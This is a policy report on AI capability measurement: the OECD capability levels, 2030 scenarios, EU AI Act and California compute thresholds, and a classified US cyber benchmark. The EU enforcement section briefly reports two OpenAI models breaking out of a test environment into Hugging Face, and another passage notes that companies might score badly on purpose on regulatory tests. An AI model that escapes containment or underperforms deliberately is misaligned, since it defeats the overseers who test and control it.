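Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and the higher levels mark the main steps towards full human ability. The experts rate each domain at the highest level at which AI performs reliably, based on benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so the experts rely more on their own judgement in those domains. They have no formula for converting the evidence into a level, whereas CAISI uses item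 response theory to calculate its index.

The OECD has also described its rating rule in two ways. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* refers to "all aspects" of an ability up to the given level, while the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires only most of them. For language, the experts put the chatbots of 2024 at level 3 because the chatbots had most of the features described at that level, even though they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn from use. Under the "all aspects" rule, they would have been at level 2.

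The scale for knowledge, learning and memory starts with solved problems such as retrieving stored information, which Google Search does well. By level 3, a system learns what information means and applies it to new situations, but does not learn in real time. At level 4, it learns gradually from interacting with the world and recognises gaps in its knowledge. At level 5, it matches people in every aspect of the ability and no longer makes things up.

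OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra easily meets level 3 and part of level 4, since mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games is a form of learning from interaction. But it may not retain what it learns. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI systems generally lose what they learn in a session unless they save it in notes or a developer trains them further. Level 3 is the safer rating for Astra, though an expert panel could reasonably argue for level 4.

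### The ratings, and which of them are out of date

The experts finished rating in November 2024, seven months before publication.

| Domain | Level | Main shortcomings in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had no body or sense of identity; robots were poor at solving problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems described in ordinary language |
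| Creativity | 3 | Chatbots reached only level 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or in the objects themselves |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needed tidy, controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

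(Metacognition is the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking.)

These ratings describe different systems, and no single machine had all the rated abilities. AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games, got the 3 for creativity, while logic-based software for jobs such as planning deliveries got the 2 for problem solving. In social interaction, OpenAI's GPT-4o got a 2 for its memory of past conversations, and Sony's robot dog AIBO got a 2 for having a body and basic perception.

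The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues still used the 2024 ratings, and the OECD does not seem to have replaced them since.

The rating for problem solving is now out of date. The experts withheld level 3 because they considered language models, including the first reasoning models, too brittle. In 2025, according to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of the main university programming contest. In 2026, OpenAI's models beat the UK's hardest simulated network.

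The 2 for metacognition is probably too low as well. A model can hardly finish a 32-step cyberattack or master an unfamiliar game without noticing and correcting its own mistakes. The low creativity rating for language models is also out of date, since by 2025 AI systems had found better algorithms for running data centres and designing chips. The ratings for manipulation and robotic intelligence are probably the least outdated. Hobbs and colleagues report that the time a Tesla can drive without human help was doubling only every 20 months, compared with every seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete.

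### From levels to jobs and schools

In 2026 the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the indicators to estimate how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years. It compares what each occupation requires in the nine domains with what AI can do, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap" index. Occupations with a smaller overall gap are more exposed to AI. If an occupation requires level 4 in both language and manipulation, for example, the ratings in the table put AI one level short in language and two in manipulation.

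Jobs built on routine information processing and administration stand out in the results, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD stresses that exposure does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. An index of this kind has to weigh levels in different domains against each other, and nothing in the scales shows that those levels are equivalent. Gaps between AI and job capabilities calculated from the 2024 ratings would also be too wide for office work, where AI has advanced most.

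For schools, the OECD suggests using the levels to identify which parts of teaching AI could change and which learning goals may need revision. It leaves the value judgements to governments. For example, even if AI can write well, governments still have to decide whether children should learn to write, because writing may also teach them to think.

### Four paths to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues used the indicators to describe scenarios for what AI might be like in 2030. They interviewed nine experts, had an OECD expert group review the results, and considered evidence up to October 2025. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, each of which includes an extrapolation of METR's 50% time horizons.

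| Scenario | Assumed growth in software task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Levels in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 2–3 | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 2–4 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 3–4 | Moore's law for computer chips |
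| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | over a month | 4–5 | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The 24 days are extrapolated from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. Eight doublings would take 56 months, until about the middle of 2030, and would lengthen the horizon to roughly 35,000 minutes (137 × 2⁸), or 24 days of 24 hours each. At 40 hours a week, that is more than 14 weeks of work, so the scenario implies considerably more capability than its summary, which refers to tasks that might take a person a month.

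The scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about whether the causes of recent progress will last. Progress stalls if larger models stop getting better or investors stop paying for them, and nobody finds a new method. It slows if training models to reason works well only in fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. For progress to continue at its recent pace, developers must keep adding computing power and find a way around AI's poor long-term memory. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, although electricity may become a limit around then.

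Progress accelerates if AI speeds up AI research. The evidence on whether it does was mixed in 2025. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that coding assistants raised the rate at which developers completed tasks by 26%, while another trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary", and the date depends heavily on it. AI would reach the levels in this scenario in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

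The first scenario was out of date almost at once. It had progress stalling at four hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the scenarios, and even the low end of METR's range for it is 5.3 hours. METR's central estimate is about 12 hours, which the "progress continues" scenario would not have reached until early 2027. AI could still stall or slow down before 2030, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

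Most of the nine experts expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The British government has also published scenarios, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, as a shared baseline for departments to test their policies against.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned a regular assessment of the evidence on advanced AI after the UK's AI summit in 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries does not include the United States, but it does include China, which is outside the international testing Network. The panel could comment on drafts, but the writers had full control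 of the text. The report makes no policy recommendations. The UK's AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

The report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A shared assessment does not remove this dilemma, but it lets governments debate what to do without first having to agree on which studies to believe.

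Bengio and colleagues present the OECD's four scenarios as the plausible range for 2030, along with the same historical parallels. They describe AI systems as "expert collaborators" if progress continues and as comparable to "human-level remote workers" if it accelerates. They mention no indicator level in either description, and apparently found the scenarios more useful than the underlying scales.

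The OECD did not reach its conclusion about 2030 independently of the Safety Report, whose conclusion seems to be the same. The OECD interviewed nine experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, six were senior advisers to it, and another worked at AISI. The Safety Report's writing team also contributed to the OECD paper.

The yearly schedule soon proved too slow, so the report's leaders began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they noted that reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the first edition came out, but that these models had since become everyday tools.

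### Is a five-level scale worth having?

The indicators are easy to understand. A minister can grasp that AI learns poorly from experience without knowing what any benchmark contains. They are also hard to saturate, because AI reaches level 5 only when it matches every aspect of a human ability. Still, in the scenario where progress accelerates, Hobbs and colleagues put AI at level 5 in seven of the nine domains by 2030, and for a variant with superintelligence they had to write ">5". The OECD may later extend the scales to cover things that people cannot do at all.

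The levels are not evenly spaced, so a rating of 3 doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The experts placed problems that AI had already solved at the lower levels and unsolved ones at the upper levels, which is why every rating came out as 2 or 3. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to stop AI from inventing facts. On the metacognition scale, AI can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3, but on the knowledge scale it doesn't stop inventing facts until level 5. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says the scales may need harmonising.

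The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. But it admits that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. Until it settles on one comparison, two governments could use the same definition and disagree about whether a company's AI had met it.

The scales also show very little about pace. In the "progress continues" scenario, the nine ratings rise by a total of 11 levels over about five years, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows about 250-fold. A yearly update would therefore change only about two ratings. The OECD designed the levels to mark differences in kind, not gradual improvement, and Hobbs and colleagues used time horizons to show the latter. The OECD could show smaller advances by listing which features of the next level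 AI already has. Its experts came close to this for vision, noting that a few systems had some level 4 abilities but were not yet reliable.

To speed up the ratings, the OECD has opened an online repository where researchers can submit tests, and it planned to survey experts monthly from 2026. The survey could help a great deal, because asking a panel whether AI can now do a particular task takes far less time than revising nine scales. The OECD also wants to create tests for abilities that no good test covers, but it does not expect to start until 2027.

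## Legal thresholds in the EU and California

The EU and California have each written a measure into law that, unlike an OECD rating, changes legal duties. Both laws use training computation, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, rather than measuring capability directly.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful or widely used enough to threaten public health, safety or basic rights on a large scale. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law as amended to July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) counts as having such capabilities unless its developer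 shows otherwise. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a computer doing a billion of them a second would need more than 300 million years to reach 10²⁵.

### What happens above the threshold

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

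The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, so officials may hear about a model before its training is finished.

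A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The model's safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must still notify it again when the facts change substantially.

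The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, so a model that clearly qualified in 2024 may not qualify in 2027. This fits the legal definition but is awkward for safety, because an old model can help an attacker as much as it did at release, even if better ones now exist. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more generally that systemic risk works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models.

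The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, use by businesses, and the number of registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, explains that a biased model can do widespread harm if enough people use it, even if it is far less capable than the most advanced models. Annex XIII gives no weights for the seven criteria, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A developer whose model is designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment,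 and must then give new reasons.

A lower threshold helps to decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 possibly above it. The Commission looks at capability in doubtful cases. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

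### Estimating the computation

For a typical large language model, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training computation in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

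| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion in use per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | one third |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times |

(DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.)

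A developer can instead multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If they achieved 40% of that, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵. The two methods differ by about 16%, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows. But a 30% error matters near the threshold, because a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10²⁵.

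Deciding which computation to count is harder than calculating the total. The Commission includes computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose answers a developer uses for distillation. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a 400-billion-parameter parent. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the parent's answers takes about 8 × 10²³. The total is roughly a quarter of the threshold, regardless of how much computation was used to train the parent.

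### Why lawmakers chose computation

Heim and Koessler made the main case for the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training computation correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They defended it as a way to find models that deserve further scrutiny, not as a measure of danger.

The biggest advantage of measuring computation is that it can be estimated before training starts, because a company has to reserve its chips by then. A benchmark can't be run until the model exists. Computation is also harder to dispute than a test score. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about whether the same model should score 63% or nearly 100%, and a legal duty that depended on such a score would soon be challenged in court.

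*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported using computation for now as an imperfect proxy. It also asked for a capability-based alternative, but conceded that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to give legal certainty by themselves. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) was more critical and called one-dimensional thresholds a significant departure from the Act's original approach of classifying AI systems by their use.

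### Why it tracks capability poorly

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the clearest evidence. It collects scores for 33 models on four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all four, although by the estimates above it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Of the two, the Act presumes only Llama 3.1 405B to have high-impact capabilities.

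More computation also goes into using models, and the threshold does not count it. When AISI raised the token limit, its estimate of the best cyber time horizon rose about sevenfold, although the models' training computation had not changed. A regulator could hardly add the computation from use to the total, because users decide how much to use after the model is on sale.

Even within one company, a stronger model can take less computation to train than a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training GPT-5 to reason.

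These developments suggest lowering the threshold, since training with 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a much more capable model than it did in 2023. But there is also a case for raising it, because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, many of them no longer close to the frontier. The threshold should fall over time if its purpose is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but rise if its purpose is to pick out the few most advanced models, as the Act's definition implies.

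### A capability score as an alternative

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a score that could identify high-impact capabilities directly. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models. In their example, the regulator multiplies each benchmark result, a fraction from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25.

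| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | DeepSeek-V3's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 0.763 | 1.98 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 3.27 | 0.551 | 1.80 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 0.662 | 1.52 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 0.884 | 1.75 |

The products add up to about 7.06, so DeepSeek-V3's score is about 1.8. A regulator would choose a reference model and treat every model at or above its score as high-impact. If the reference were GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, DeepSeek-V3 would qualify but Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 0.52, would not. The computation threshold implies the opposite classification for both models.

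In the same data, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, ranked third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with known failures, but a regulator that used it would have exempted a leading model because of a faulty setup.

If test scores had legal consequences, companies would also have a reason to score badly. The study proposes prescribing the test procedure in detail, banning training on the test questions, and replacing the company's result with the regulator's if officials get a higher score using the same method. It also expects reputation to help, since customers avoid models with low scores. Reputation is a weaker deterrent if a company can score poorly on the regulator's benchmark but publish a good result on another.

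Weak models would be given only the cheapest test, to save money. In the study's example, a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted the benchmarks and the reference model reviewed every six months. That now looks like the minimum frequency, since by spring 2026 all four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 87% on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-4o had scored 44%.

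*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the same collection, proposed combining capability measures with safety benchmarks for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would relate more closely to the harms the law is meant to prevent, but such benchmarks are still in development.

### How the EU can revise the threshold

The Commission must change the threshold or add benchmarks to it when necessary to keep up with technology. It would do so through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted by an existing law. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Those six months, which do not include the time needed to write the rule, are longer than AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber horizons.

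The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission can designate that model without changing the threshold for all the others, so an alert suits a model like DeepSeek-V3 better than a new threshold would. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

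The Joint Research Centre supplies technical advice. The European Commission (2025) reported that a pool of outside experts, run by the centre from September 2024 to June 2025, produced six studies on computation, capability, reach and risk. The studies are non-binding advice to the Commission.

For the longer term, Article 15 obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology bodies, the institutions that maintain standards for quantities such as mass and time. However, the article concerns the accuracy and robustness of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and it sets no deadline for any benchmark.

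The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the Act on 8 July, but the threshold in the consolidated text is still 10²⁵.

### The Code of Practice and formal standards

The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations without specifying what they are. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

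The Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test itself and isn't caused by a fault such as a missing file. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Developers must elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, so a cyber test with a small token budget might not meet the standard. Construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended ability, is closely related to both requirements.

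Companies must normally also involve independent outside evaluators. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that this profession is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, has since published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

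Formal standards have moved more slowly. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards, and companies that follow them would be presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their lateness was one of its reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk rules. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that those rules will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's original request covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, for which the Code serves as a substitute.

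The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards together. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into categories. Neither would help an official decide whether a language model is among the most advanced in the world.

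### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

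The EU has few staff to exercise these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, about one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold a year earlier. That July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

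The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mätzler wrote that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The threshold has therefore had a practical effect, since it helps decide who must answer which questions. But officials asked about the incidents because something had gone wrong, which they could not have learned from an estimate of computation.

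### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. President Biden used the same 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 order that President Trump later revoked.

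| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Additional test | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
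| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | The state legislature |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting that rules based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both below its threshold, and California cannot designate such models individually, as the EU can. A mistake has smaller consequences, however, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. The EU and California thresholds are both public, unlike the one in the classified American cyber benchmark of 2026, so developers can work out whether their models exceed them.

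SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. A capability score would do worse than computation on all three criteria, so the department may well recommend keeping computation even if its link with capability continues to weaken.

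## The classified US benchmark for cyber capability

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a threshold based on a model's hacking ability, as measured by classified tests, rather than on the amount of computation used to train it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold. The government has not published the tests or the threshold.

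### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to such models.

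| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST) |
| Determine the threshold | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department |

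(CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.)

NIST therefore has a role in how officials build the tests, but it is not listed as having a role in setting the threshold. The order also leaves unclear whether the NSA director determines only the threshold or also whether a particular model has crossed it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the order as covering both.

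Developers help to design the framework but not the benchmark. The order gives academics no part in choosing the tasks or checking the scores. Its only mention of researchers is that agencies may share assessments with them "as appropriate".

A company about to finish a model that is very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets. "Trusted partners", such as a bank or an electricity company, get access next. The company and the government choose them together, and they can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get hold of it. The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public may wait longer than that for the model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs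 AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so designation is partly a way to give defenders a head start.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. Just Security pointed out that the president would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to impose one lawfully.

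But the scheme is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, noted that a company can refuse to give access to its model but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark the developer "can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The company may not learn how its model scored.

### The framework since August

The White House met its deadline, at least formally. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to an official, the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, its metrics or the date when companies would start using it.

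The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters a great deal to the UK's AISI, whose cyber time horizons depend on early access to American models. In September, Hale (2026) had already reported, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, on a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secret framework, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised.

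In early August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open models to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The exclusion may help American companies compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them once people have copied them, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access if officials discover a problem later. The NSA could still run its benchmark on any open model after release, since the order's benchmarking process doesn't exempt them.

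It is also unclear how much of the programme is running. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," but did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational.

In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name those models or connect them to section 3. No designation of a covered frontier model seems to have become public, but the order does not require an announcement, so the NSA may have designated several models or none.

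### Is it licensing after all?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the government now licenses models in practice. Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which the company then had to withdraw worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner concedes that no single step is a licence, but a company that has seen a rival suddenly lose its product will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

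The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, and some of its scenarios are hypothetical, such as one in which the Republican Party gets early access to a new model and the Democratic Party doesn't. But its main argument has become stronger since. If the administration has rejected models, as VandeHei reports, then some companies need its approval in practice, regardless of the order's terms. VandeHei saw the same secrecy but called the government's approach smart and proactive.

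It is much less certain that the classified benchmark has played any part in these decisions. The export controls came seven weeks before the framework was finished. A measured threshold could make such interventions more predictable, because companies would know that officials act on a score rather than a rumour or a grudge. But companies would have to know the threshold, or at least trust whoever applies it.

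### CAISI's role shrinks

Before the order, the government's main tester of AI models was CAISI, the NIST centre behind the index of American and Chinese models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Some officials felt the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, Gizmodo reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

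The centre also kept losing directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed after four days in April, and Transformer linked this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) identified Chris Fall as the new director. He resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

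Accounts of when CAISI stopped publishing seem to conflict, so the order of events matters.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May | The Commerce Department removes details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that officials have told CAISI to pause public reports |
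| 8 July | CAISI completes its public assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| Late July | CAISI and the UK's AISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| After 14 August | NIST posts an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 |
| 8 November | The Associated Press (AP) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

The June instruction was for a pause while agencies carried out the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. The instruction did not stop every report. The three later items all concern Chinese models, so officials may have exempted foreign models or approved reports one at a time. The administration does not seem to have explained its reasons.

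CAISI's publications also became narrower. The AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of how much Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that the latest evaluations reportedly no longer included such findings. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had also asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and help other researchers build better tests.

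The centre still publishes advice on how to test models, but its public results seem to have stopped after the summer. NIST lists two documents under the centre's new name. One covers preparing for incidents during training and testing. The other, a draft open for comment until February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. The AP's November statement is therefore too broad if it includes guidance on methods.

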